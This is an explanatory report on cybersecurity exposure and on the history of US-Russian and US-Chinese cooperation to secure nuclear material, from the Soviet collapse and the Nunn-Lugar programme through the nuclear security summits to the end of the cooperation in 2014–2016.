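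Cyberattacks cross borders through shared software, finance and supply chains. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program built into software all over the world. When the flaw became public in December, companies in China and the United States rushed to repair it. In November 2023 the LockBit gang, whose alleged leader is Russian, attacked the New York brokerage of ICBC, China's largest bank. The attack disrupted trading in US government bonds and left the brokerage temporarily owing $9 billion to an American bank. An attack that stops a Chinese port or an American chip designer also harms customers and suppliers in the other country.

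But the exposure is unequal. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in many countries. China was largely unaffected because few Chinese organisations use CrowdStrike, and an attack through the same software would probably have spared it too. The Chinese government has been replacing American software in government offices and state companies for years, which gradually reduces the number of software flaws the two countries share.

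Russia is less exposed to criminals than the United States or China, because many Russian-speaking gangs forbid their members to attack Russian targets. The United States is probably the most exposed of the three, because it has many rich companies that pay ransoms and has long been al-Qaeda's main target. China has had less trouble with criminals and terrorists, although in 2022 Islamic State's Afghan branch attacked a Kabul hotel used by Chinese visitors.

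China is at a disadvantage in defence, however, because Anthropic had not given any Chinese organisation access to Mythos by July 2026. When organisations with access fix software used in both countries, Chinese users can install the updates too. But those organisations have little reason to look for flaws in software used only in China. If a criminal gang stole Mythos, it could search that software for flaws with a better model than the ones available to the Chinese companies defending it.

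## How did the United States and Russia come to secure Soviet nuclear material together?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads and enough plutonium and highly enriched uranium to make thousands more. More than 11,000 of the warheads were on long-range missiles and bombers in four of the new countries: Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2015), a survey for members of the US Congress.

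The Soviet state had protected its nuclear material mainly by controlling people. Soldiers guarded the gates, the secret police watched the staff, and most weapons workers lived in closed cities. Few sites had instruments that could detect uranium in somebody's pocket. Sites kept records of how much material they should have, but often nobody had measured how much was there. In the summer of 1993 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed that the country had up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. That was much more than American analysts had thought, according to the National Security Archive (2014), which publishes declassified documents.

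After 1991 the borders were open and many guards and scientists went unpaid. In July 1994 the American embassy in Moscow reported that workers at Russia's two nuclear weapons laboratories had not been paid for three months, and warned that this made thefts more likely. Americans began to speak of "loose nukes", meaning poorly guarded weapons or fissile material.

### Thefts and stings

Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer at the Luch research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow, was the first known thief of bomb-grade material in Russia. CSIS's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* describes him as a loyal employee of more than 25 years, whose job included weighing and accounting for the uranium. Between May and September 1992 he stole 50 to 70 grams at a time while his colleagues were out smoking, according to the American television programme Frontline, which interviewed him. The institute's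 rules allowed for a small loss in processing, so the books still balanced, and there were no detectors at the doors. He took about 1.5 kilograms in total, which must have required between 21 and 30 thefts.

The institute never noticed. In October police stopped Smirnov at Podolsk railway station during an unrelated investigation and found the uranium. About 90 percent of it was uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, compared with 0.7 percent in natural uranium.

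*Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002) lists ten cases between 1992 and 1995 that involved plutonium or highly enriched uranium from the former Soviet Union. The largest was the theft of 4.5 kilograms of uranium from a naval shipyard in northern Russia, which was discovered because a suspect's brother asked a colleague to help find a buyer. On 10 August 1994, German police posing as buyers seized 363 grams of plutonium in Munich. That December, an anonymous tip led Czech police to 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a parked car in Prague.

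The ten cases involved a total of less than 0.4 kilograms of plutonium and about 15.4 kilograms of uranium, of which some 8.4 kilograms was uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that a country making its first bomb might need about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Together, the material would have supplied roughly a third of what one such bomb requires.

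Most of the thieves were employees who acted alone and stole because they were poor. They were bad at selling the material, and in most cases the buyer was an undercover officer. These purchases caused a political scandal in Germany, because the police and the intelligence service seemed to have created the demand that brought the plutonium to Munich. There is no evidence in any of the ten cases that a terrorist group was about to buy enough material for a bomb.

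But these are only the cases that were discovered, and a competent thief with a real customer would probably have gone undetected. The official Russian figures don't settle the matter either. Potter and Sokova quote one senior official who counted at least 23 attempted thefts of nuclear material in ten years and another who spoke of 52 thefts. They also report that Russian researchers and journalists suspected the government of inventing or altering one of the ten cases, a seizure of 3 kilograms in St Petersburg, so that it would have something to report to the IAEA. The thefts did prove that an ordinary employee could carry bomb-grade uranium out of a Russian institute without anyone noticing it was gone.

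### A law that nearly failed

The American programme began before any of these thefts. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to overthrow President Gorbachev, and for three days it was unclear who controlled the country's nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wanted the United States to help before things got worse.

His first attempt failed. In November Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the equivalent committee in the House of Representatives, put $1 billion of aid for the Soviet Union into the annual defence bill. According to the Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill*, conservative Republicans revolted against it first. Democrats then turned on it too, because their leaders were accusing President George H. W. Bush of neglecting problems at home, a message that had just won a Democrat a surprise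 victory in Pennsylvania. Nunn withdrew the plan and blamed the "shortsightedness" of his fellow legislators and Bush.

Less than two weeks later he tried again with Richard Lugar, a Republican from Indiana. They asked for less than half as much money and concentrated on the weapons. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, recalls in an account published by Russia Matters that it was too late in the year for hearings, so the senators attached their proposal to another bill. The Senate passed it by 86 votes to 8, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation that later attacked the programme. Bush signed the law, the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act, on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

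Ashton Carter, who advised the senators and later became Secretary of Defense, said that nobody had ever seen a nuclear state fall apart. The U.S. Department of Defense quotes him as calling it "brand-new to history, really, requiring new thought".

The act let the Secretary of Defense spend up to $400 million to destroy Soviet nuclear, chemical and other weapons, to move, store and guard those awaiting destruction, and to set up checks against their spread. It provided no new money. The Pentagon had to use funds that Congress had already given it for operations and maintenance, so the armed forces had little reason to hurry. *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (GAO, 1992), a report by Congress's auditors, found that most of the $400 million still had no specific project in July 1992. Congress later gave the programme its own budget. *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* (Woolf, 2002)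 puts it at about $300 million to $400 million a year, little more than a thousandth of American defence spending.

Before a country could receive help, Congress also required the president to certify that it was committed to, among other things, paying part of the cost, letting Americans verify the destruction of its weapons, and keeping material from those weapons out of new ones. The country also had to be committed to respecting human rights and forgoing military modernisation beyond its legitimate defence needs.

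### How the aid worked

In June 1992, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed what officials called the umbrella agreement, which set the legal terms for all the Pentagon's later projects in Russia. Russia accepted almost all the liability if something went wrong. It agreed not to sue the United States or its contractors, and to protect them from claims by others. Few companies would otherwise have agreed to work around warheads or toxic rocket fuel, since one accident could have bankrupted them. The agreement also exempted the aid from Russian taxes and customs duties, and gave American officials the right to check how Russia used the equipment.

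Narrower agreements with individual Russian ministries then covered each type of work. To destroy missiles, for example, the two sides first drew up a list of what the Russians needed, such as cranes, cutting tools and railway wagons. The Pentagon hired a contractor, usually American, to buy and deliver the equipment. Russian workers removed the missiles from their silos and cut them up. In later projects the contractor also hired Russian companies to do this work, and the Pentagon paid for each stage after its representatives had confirmed the result. For several years afterwards, American auditors could return to check whether the equipment was still there and how the Russians were using it.

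The Russian government received mostly goods and services and very little cash, which made the aid harder to steal or divert. This also helped the programme win support in Congress, because much of the money went to American companies.

But the Americans could verify only part of the disarmament. They and the inspectors for the arms control treaty START could count the destroyed missiles, silos, bombers and submarines. They could not verify the dismantling of the warheads, because Russia did that itself and did not let Americans watch.

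The checks could also fail to show what mattered most, whether Russia would use what the Americans built. In the 1990s the Pentagon agreed to build a plant in Siberia to dispose of fuel from old missiles. It had spent nearly $100 million on the plant by 2002, when Russia disclosed that it had already used the fuel to launch satellites.

### Moving the warheads to Russia

The Congressional Research Service's figures show what Congress provided for the main types of work.

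| Work | Money | Budget years |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying missiles, bombers and submarines in Russia | $1,774 million | 1993–2014 |
| The same work in Ukraine | $594 million | 1993–2015 |
| The same work in Kazakhstan | $65 million | 1994–1996 |
| The same work in Belarus | $3 million | 1994–1996 |
| Safe transport of warheads | about $409 million | 1992–2011 |
| Pentagon security work at warhead stores | about $840 million | 1995–2011 |
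| Containers and a store at Mayak for material from warheads | about $484 million | 1992–2001 |
| Energy Department work on nuclear material and some warhead sites | about $6.4 billion, including work in other countries | 1993–2014 |

Some of the early aid was simple. The Pentagon spent $3.1 million on armoured blankets to protect warheads from gunfire during transport. It also provided containers, emergency vehicles, and equipment to make railway wagons safer.

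The Russian army had moved the short-range weapons back to Russia by May 1992, but the long-range ones took much longer because the new governments could bargain with them. Ukraine bargained hardest. In January 1994 it agreed with the United States and Russia to give up its warheads in return for American aid, Russian reactor fuel and security assurances, which Russia broke when it seized Crimea in 2014. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in April 1995, Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus that November, after which Russia was the only former Soviet state with nuclear weapons.

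The Congressional Research Service says that the promise of American money and expertise helped win these agreements. The three governments also had other reasons to agree, since each wanted good relations with the West and Moscow had kept the codes for launching the missiles. But dismantling a missile base was expensive, and none of the three could easily afford it. When President Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan met Nunn and Lugar in November 1992, he asked how much of the money his country could expect.

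### Project Sapphire

In autumn 1993 the American government learned that Kazakhstan also had roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a badly protected factory at Ust-Kamenogorsk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Sapphire* (1995). The uranium was left over from a Soviet submarine project. Andy Weber, an American diplomat, and Elwood Gift, an engineer, inspected it in March 1994, and tests showed that it was about 90 percent uranium-235. American officials believed that Iran and Iraq were looking for such material across the region.

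That October a team of 31 Americans flew in to pack the uranium. They worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, for four weeks, and filled 448 shipping containers. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how trucks took it out of the plant on a freezing November night. On 20 and 21 November two large military aircraft carried it to Delaware, refuelling in the air. The US government then trucked it to Tennessee to dilute it for use as reactor fuel.

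The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* puts the amount of uranium at 581 kilograms, enough for about 20 bombs by the IAEA's measure. This one operation removed about 60 times as much uranium-235 as the police recovered in all ten cases of theft. The United States paid Kazakhstan for the uranium, probably $25 million to $30 million in cash and aid.

The operation went smoothly because Kazakhstan had no use for the uranium and wanted to be rid of it. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Nazarbayev started the project himself, with Russia's full knowledge. The former Soviet Union had 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material outside warheads, a thousand times as much as at Ust-Kamenogorsk. Most of it was in Russia, which, unlike Kazakhstan, meant to keep most of its share.

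### Locks, scales and laboratories

The US Department of Energy paid for the protection, control and accounting of material that would stay in Russia. Protection means fences, strong doors, alarms and radiation detectors that react when someone carries material out. Control means limiting who can reach the material, such as by requiring two people to open a vault. Accounting means weighing and measuring all the material so that staff notice if any is missing. Any one of these, done well, might have stopped Smirnov in Podolsk.

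American and Russian teams usually improved a building's security in two stages. They first made quick, inexpensive improvements, such as blocking windows, replacing locks and putting up barriers, to delay a thief until guards arrived. Later they installed alarms, cameras and electronic access systems suited to the site. The department identified 243 buildings at 105 sites that needed this work.

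Talks between the two governments on securing the material began slowly. At first Russia's atomic energy ministry offered the Americans only a factory line that handled low-enriched uranium, which is useless for a bomb. The two countries' weapons laboratories made more progress by dealing with each other directly. Their scientists had first worked together in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cite a judgment that these experiments laid the foundation for later cooperation. In February 1992 Siegfried Hecker, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, visited the two secret Russian cities where his counterparts designed nuclear weapons. Joint physics experiments followed.

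In 1994 the Department of Energy let its laboratories sign security contracts directly with Russian institutes. By the end of that year the two sides had secured a building at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow that held enough uranium for several bombs and had lacked a proper fence. The Russian institutes did much of the design and installation themselves, so they earned income and their staff knew how to repair the equipment. The scientists trusted one another more than the diplomats did, partly because they had spent their careers on the same problems.

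### Work for the weapons scientists

The scientists were another worry. After visiting the region in November 1992, Nunn said it had people who could build weapons of mass destruction and missiles but had great difficulty supporting their families. Vladimir Nechai, who directed one of the two Russian weapons laboratories and had been unable to pay his staff, killed himself in October 1996.

The United States and several partners set up science centres in Moscow and Kiev that gave former weapons scientists grants for civilian research. The grants were meant to stop them from selling their knowledge to other countries or terrorist groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on such projects. The Department of Energy ran a similar programme through its own laboratories, but auditors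 found in 1999 that little more than a third of the money had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. Most of the rest had gone to the American laboratories.

It is hard to tell how well this worked. A grant of a few hundred dollars a month helped a lot in Russia in 1995, and there was no known exodus of bomb designers to Iran or North Korea. But most of these people were patriotic, had families in the closed cities and might have stayed without the grants. The grants were also part-time and didn't stop anyone from continuing to design weapons for Russia.

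The uranium trade brought in far more money. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, which Russia would first dilute for use in power stations. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) explains that the two countries also negotiated access and monitoring measures for the trade. The purchases took twenty years and earned Russia about $17 billion. The deal was separate from the Nunn-Lugar programme, but it gave the atomic energy ministry a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Even so, when the two sides concluded the contract in January 1994, Mikhailov complained that the "battle for world uranium markets has become a genuine hot war".

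### Quarrels over access

The two sides argued about access throughout the programme, because the Americans wanted to see what they were paying for and the Russians didn't want foreigners inside their most secret buildings.

Cooperation went worst at Mayak, a nuclear complex in the Urals where the Pentagon agreed to help build a fortified warehouse for plutonium and uranium from dismantled warheads. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999) found that Russia had not paid its share, so the estimated cost to the United States had risen from $275 million to $413 million. The project was about three years late, and the two sides had postponed the second of its two buildings. Including the second building and help with preparing and moving the plutonium, the total cost to the United States could have reached nearly $1.3 billion.

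Washington also wanted proof that the material in the store came from weapons and would never go back into them. But the shape and composition of a warhead's plutonium core are among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets. Russia also planned to turn the cores into plain pieces of metal before packing them, after which an inspector could not tell from their shape whether the plutonium came from weapons. American experts worked on instruments that would show only a yes or no result for tests such as whether a container held weapons-grade plutonium, without showing the measurements themselves. Negotiators drafted an agreement but did not conclude it.

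The first building was ready in December 2003, and Russia started loading it in July 2006. The Congressional Research Service says it could hold material from the equivalent of 25,000 warheads, but Russia later planned to store much less there. So the United States had paid for one of the best-protected nuclear stores in the world but had little say in how much material went into it.

Elsewhere, lack of access held back the security work. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, from 2001, reported that Russian worries about secrecy still hindered the installation of security systems for several hundred tonnes of material. It includes a photograph of a gate left open and unattended at a Russian nuclear site. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, from March 2003, found that the systems installed over about ten years helped protect 32 percent of Russia's weapons-usable material.

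A detailed plan of a warhead store's weak points would have been as valuable to an American war planner as to a security engineer, so for years Russia would not even tell the Americans how many of its stores needed improvement. Russian officials also complained that American teams could visit Russian nuclear sites while Russians had no similar right in the United States. This arrangement was hard to change because American contracting rules do not let the Pentagon hand over equipment without checking that the recipient uses it properly.

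The two sides found some ways around the problem. At naval sites, the Kurchatov Institute acted as an intermediary that both the Russian navy and the Americans trusted. An agreement in February 2003 gave the Americans limited access to warhead stores. Two years later, Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin promised at a summit in Bratislava to speed up the work, and Russia identified the remaining stores where it needed help. GAO reported that by 2007 the two American departments had improved security at 62 warhead sites and planned to secure 35 more by the end of 2008. But Russia still refused access to two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material.

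### Why both governments agreed

Russia needed the money because its economy was collapsing and START obliged it to destroy hundreds of missiles, which is slow and expensive. The programme also gave Moscow sole control of the Soviet arsenal, which it wanted even more than the money. Every warhead that left Ukraine, Kazakhstan or Belarus went to Russia, which might otherwise have had three new nuclear powers on its borders.

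Fear of theft seems to have mattered less to Moscow, at least at first. When American diplomats asked two Russian officials about nuclear smuggling in January 1992, the officials dismissed the press reports as unreliable and said that any problem was more likely to be in Central Asia. Russian views changed as the war in Chechnya brought terrorism to Moscow. In November 1995 Chechen fighters directed a television crew to a package of radioactive caesium they had buried in a Moscow park. By then the two countries had already been cooperating for several years. Russia had not needed to fear theft as much as the United States did, because the American offer served its other aims well enough.

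The United States worried more about a collapsing Russia than a strong one. American nuclear weapons could deter the Russian government, which had cities and armed forces to lose, but not a thief or an unidentified buyer. Nunn told the Senate in 1991 that the world was about to see either the greatest destruction of nuclear weapons in history or their greatest spread. William Perry, who became Secretary of Defense in 1994, called the programme "defense by other means" because it destroyed missiles that Russia had aimed at the United States.

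The programme was also cheap by the standards of military budgets. It cost less than $3 billion in total over its first seven years, less than the United States spent each year on developing missile defence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda*.

### How much danger did it remove?

By January 2014 the programme had helped deactivate 7,616 warheads and destroy 2,531 missiles, 1,187 launchers and silos, 155 bombers and 33 submarines. These totals, which supporters often cited, are weak evidence that the programme reduced the risk of terrorism, because no terrorist group could have stolen and launched an intercontinental missile. Russia would also have retired many of these weapons without the programme, since they were old and START required it, though the programme probably made the process faster and safer.

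Removing warheads from three countries reduced the danger of theft more directly, since it left fewer places to guard and fewer governments to rely on. Project Sapphire eliminated one risk. The security work in Russia is harder to judge. Protecting 32 percent of the material by 2003 sounds poor, and if thieves look for the weakest site, it might have reduced the danger by less than a third. But the Americans gained access to research institutes and naval fuel stores long before the main weapons plants. These places held less material, but most of the known thefts had happened there.

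Potter and Sokova found no confirmed theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium from the region between mid-1995 and 1998, with one possible exception. About 2 kilograms of uranium disappeared from an institute in Sukhumi, in a part of Georgia that had broken away in a civil war, and nobody has found it. The new locks and detectors may have caused the lull, or the remaining smugglers may have been better at hiding. In December 1998 the Russian security service said it had stopped a group of workers at a nuclear site in the Urals from stealing 18.5 kilograms of nuclear material, more than in the ten earlier cases combined. Detectors at the door are least likely to prevent this kind of organised theft by insiders, who may be able to switch them off.

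The best evidence for the programme is probably what the teams found when they arrived. Buildings with enough uranium for a bomb were secured by a padlock, and the teams left them with alarms, cameras and a measured inventory. That must have stopped some thefts, though nobody can count them. But in 2020 GAO reported that the Department of Energy had not finished all the planned improvements by the time cooperation ended in late 2014, and that there was now little specific information about security at the Russian sites.

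Critics said that the programme helped Russia to arm, and the Cato Institute called the act "a wasteful and dangerous illusion". They argued that even aid in the form of cranes and fences saved Russia money that it could spend on new weapons. Russia did begin to deploy a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, in 1997.

The strength of this objection depends on what Russia would have spent without American help. If the United States pays $100 million for a job on which Russia would have spent $20 million, it frees $20 million for Russia to spend on other things, and the other $80 million buys additional security. In the early 1990s Russia would probably have spent very little on guarding nuclear material. It could barely pay its soldiers, and it failed to pay its share at Mayak even after promising to. American aid therefore freed little money for its army. The critics had a better case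 on the missiles, because START obliged Russia to destroy many of them at its own expense.

Congress had tried to prevent this with its conditions, but they were clumsy. In 2002 the Bush administration could not certify that Russia was committed to its agreements on chemical and biological weapons, so new projects stopped for months until Congress allowed a waiver. The delay also affected the protection of warheads, which was unrelated to the complaint and in America's own interest. By 2012 the critics' argument had become stronger because Russia had grown rich enough from oil and gas to pay for much of the work itself, and its officials were preparing to let the umbrella agreement lapse.

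## What did the nuclear security summits add, and why did the cooperation end?

The Nunn-Lugar programme and related American projects dealt mostly with the former Soviet Union. But dozens of other countries had highly enriched uranium or plutonium, often because a nuclear power had supplied them with research reactors and fuel. Some of these reactors were on university campuses with few guards. In a speech in Prague in April 2009, President Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security, and proposed securing all vulnerable nuclear material within four years. A year later he invited other leaders to Washington for the first nuclear security summit.

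### Promises with a deadline

Forty-seven countries attended the Washington summit in April 2010. Fifty-three attended the summits in Seoul in 2012 and The Hague in 2014, and 52 attended the last one, in Washington in 2016. The hosts did not invite Iran or North Korea.

Each leader brought a promise about his or her own country, known as a "house gift". The organisers did not try to negotiate a new treaty, which would have taken years and could have been watered down by reluctant governments. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* gives examples of house gifts such as returning weapons-usable material to its supplier, training guards and updating national laws. At the next summit, about two years later, the leaders reported on what they had done. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 29 countries made more than 50 specific pledges in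 2010 alone.

From 2012, groups of countries also made joint promises, called "gift baskets". These let willing governments go further than the summit's final statement, which needed everyone's consent. The Arms Control Association's *A New Era for Nuclear Security* counts 18 gift baskets in 2016, on subjects that included theft by insiders and cybersecurity. CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit* reports that many participants thought the gift baskets contained the most substantive commitments, and that the organisers wanted leaders to attend mainly for the effect on officials at home. When a president needed something to announce, ministries had to make security repairs they had put off for years.

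The summits also revived an amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material that members had agreed on in 2005. The convention originally required members to protect civilian material only while it travelled between countries. The amendment extended this duty to material in domestic use, storage and transport, but two thirds of the members had to ratify it before it could take effect. The United States did not finish ratifying it until July 2015, and it entered into force on 8 May 2016.

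### What the summits removed

The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) gives the official results. Participants made more than 260 national promises at the first three summits and kept over three-quarters of them. More than 80 countries ratified the treaty amendment after 2009. Governments removed highly enriched uranium and plutonium from more than 50 facilities in 30 countries, or confirmed that they had diluted the material. Fourteen countries and Taiwan gave up all they had, and South America now has none. Obama put the total at more than 3.8 tonnes, enough for over 150 bombs.

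These are the organiser's own figures, based largely on what governments reported about themselves. The United States had been removing such material for years before 2010, so some of it would have moved without a summit, but the summit deadlines probably helped. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up about four bombs' worth of uranium and finished in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. Some of that uranium had been at an institute in Kharkiv that Russian forces shelled in 2022.

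The 3.8 tonnes removed was only about 0.2 percent of the world's roughly 2,000 tonnes of weapons-usable material, but weight is a poor measure of the danger because thieves look for the weakest site. The 50 or so facilities had held about 76 kilograms each on average, enough for three bombs. Emptying them did more for safety than taking the same amount from a well-guarded store in Russia or the United States.

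The summits did very little about military material. This material makes up 83 percent of the world's weapons-usable material, or about 1,660 tonnes, and falls outside international mechanisms, according to the *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which Nunn co-founded in 2001. The amended convention does not cover military material either. In 2016 the United States and Britain described how they protect their own, but several countries would not sign even a modest joint statement on the subject. NTI notes that the summit did not identify a forum for discussing it further.

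Civilian material did not get binding standards either. Jenna Parker, a nuclear security analyst quoted in Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk*, complained in 2016 that the global system had no international standards and no minimum arrangements for countries to share information or review each other's security. A government that broke a summit promise faced some embarrassment but no other penalty. The summits ended in 2016 because Obama's term was ending and the participants had agreed to stop. After that, governments no longer had to report to a gathering of national leaders, and a contact group of senior officials took over.

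### Resolution 1540 and the Global Initiative

Two older arrangements didn't depend on the summits. In early 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, admitted that he had helped supply nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. That April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which forbids every state to help non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against this, guard and account for the relevant materials, and control their borders and exports.

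Resolution 1540 binds all members of the United Nations, including those that never joined the relevant treaties. But it calls for "appropriate effective" measures without defining them, and the committee that oversees it cannot inspect or punish anyone. The committee mostly collects national reports and matches countries that need help with others that can provide it. In November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council voted unanimously to extend the committee's mandate by ten years. Russia could easily support the extension because it did not require Russia to admit Americans to its sites.

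Presidents George W. Bush and Putin announced the other arrangement, the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, in St Petersburg in July 2006. It is a voluntary partnership that the United States and Russia co-chair. Members accept eight principles, including guarding material, detecting smugglers and denying terrorists money and refuge. Thirteen countries attended the first meeting, and membership later reached 90.

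Most of its work was training. According to NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)*, Kazakhstan and eight other countries simulated a terrorist seizure of a nuclear facility near Almaty in 2008, and the Netherlands held a mock trial in 2015. The two chairs kept their posts that year, despite the crisis over Ukraine. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT* (2019) reports that in June 2019 Putin still told members it was important to continue their work despite the difficult global situation.

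In 2022 the Global Initiative paused all official meetings "until further notice". NTI's page on the initiative, maintained until April 2026, lists no later meeting. Both chairs must agree even to admit a new member, so the other members cannot easily continue without them.

### Laboratories and spies in China

The United States also worked with China on nuclear security, though on a much smaller scale than with Russia. Siegfried Hecker, the Los Alamos director who had visited Russia's secret nuclear cities in 1992, went to China in 1994. He found a programme that had suffered from years of isolation and a lack of expertise, rather than the kind of turmoil he had seen in Russia and expected to see again. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that security practices at the main civilian nuclear institute in Beijing were "lax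 or non-existent".

American and Chinese laboratories held workshops from 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. Officials in Washington limited the work to a few subjects, such as guarding nuclear material and verifying arms control agreements. In June 1998 the two sides showed Chinese officials in Beijing how security devices could work together to protect a site.

The Chinese weapons scientists wanted to do more, including basic physics and work on the safety of warheads. In the early 1980s they had asked for help with the electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a warhead without a code. The US Department of Energy refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

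The exchanges ended over accusations of spying. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine warhead. In May 1999 a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, reported publicly that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. The Cox report also criticized the exchanges, alleging in a passage quoted by the USC U.S.-China Institute that managers of China's weapons academy had visited American laboratories "to acquire information and collect intelligence". Beijing denied stealing nuclear secrets.

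The FBI investigated Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information.

An expert panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained American warhead secrets by spying, but thought it had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel urged the government to weigh the laboratory contacts separately, because they might improve safety and help stop the spread of weapons. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos until 1997 and so has an interest in the question, says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage there. The panel had no such stake and still saw possible value in the contacts.

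Congress and American agencies discouraged further exchanges, and China broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), a paper from the Livermore weapons laboratory, says the exchanges had only just begun to benefit national security.

In 2004 Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume the work. But General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, first required a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and benefited both sides. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "mutually beneficial". Hu explained that the Cox report had humiliated the Chinese scientists too, because even their families now suspected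 them of stealing their achievements. The Americans never sent the letter, and the weapons laboratories did not resume their programme.

Work with China's civilian institutes recovered much better. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that nuclear terrorism was not a problem in China, and he needed several visits to persuade them otherwise.

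In 2011, as part of the summit process, the United States and China agreed to build a nuclear security centre in Beijing. It opened on 18 March 2016 and trains people from China and the wider region. Hecker thinks China's military sites also benefited by learning from the civilian institutes. But he admits that the Americans do not know how much these sites changed, because they lost direct contact with them after 1999. He now describes military and technical cooperation between the two countries on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent".

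### One kilogram in Nigeria

China and the United States could still work together on uranium in other countries. China had supplied several states, including Ghana and Nigeria, with small research reactors that ran on uranium enriched to about 90 percent. According to NTI, China agreed to pay for converting these reactors to safer fuel as part of a deal that included a facility for testing that fuel. China and the United States first converted a prototype in China in 2016. Ghana's reactor followed in 2017 and Nigeria's in October 2018.

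In December 2018 an aircraft took the old Nigerian fuel to China. American, Chinese, Russian and Czech experts and IAEA inspectors monitored the loading, according to NNSA (2018), the American nuclear weapons agency. Defense News' *How the US and China collaborated to get nuclear material* (2019) reports that the operation took place hours after President Trump had threatened China with a larger American arsenal. Boko Haram, a terrorist group active in northern Nigeria, had made the operation more urgent.

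The fuel weighed just over a kilogram, perhaps a twenty-fifth of what a first bomb would need. None of the countries had an interest in leaving it there, and they could remove it without revealing military secrets. China got its own uranium back, and the United States saw another country cleared of such fuel. Russia took part even though it had ended most such work on its own territory four years earlier.

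### How the work in Russia stopped

In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the umbrella agreement, due to expire the following June. The two governments then agreed on a narrower replacement. It let the US Department of Energy keep working with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, but ended the American programme with the Russian defence ministry. By then the Americans had finished major improvements at warhead stores and naval fuel sites. They had not completed the planned training, testing and maintenance, according to Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn in the Belfer Center's *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*.

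Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, days before the summit in The Hague. While there, the leaders of the other seven members of the G8, a group of rich democracies and Russia, suspended Russia from the group. In April the US Department of Energy froze much of its civil nuclear cooperation with Russia.

At a meeting in Moscow in December, Russian officials told the Americans that Rosatom would no longer accept help with security at its sites, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). The decision stopped American-funded work throughout Russia's nuclear weapons complex, at all the plants that process nuclear material in bulk, and at most other sites with large amounts of it. Congress voted the same month to withhold the $92.3 million that the Energy Department had requested for security work in Russia. Arms Control Association's *Most U.S.-Russian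 Nuclear Work Ends* (2015) notes that much of the work with Rosatom had been due to continue until 2018.

Some projects survived, including the return of Russian-supplied uranium from other countries and security work at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow. But Russia stayed away from the 2016 Washington summit, complaining that the organisers had not worked closely enough with it on the agenda. That October, Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research and ended joint work on converting its reactors to safer fuel, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States* (2016).

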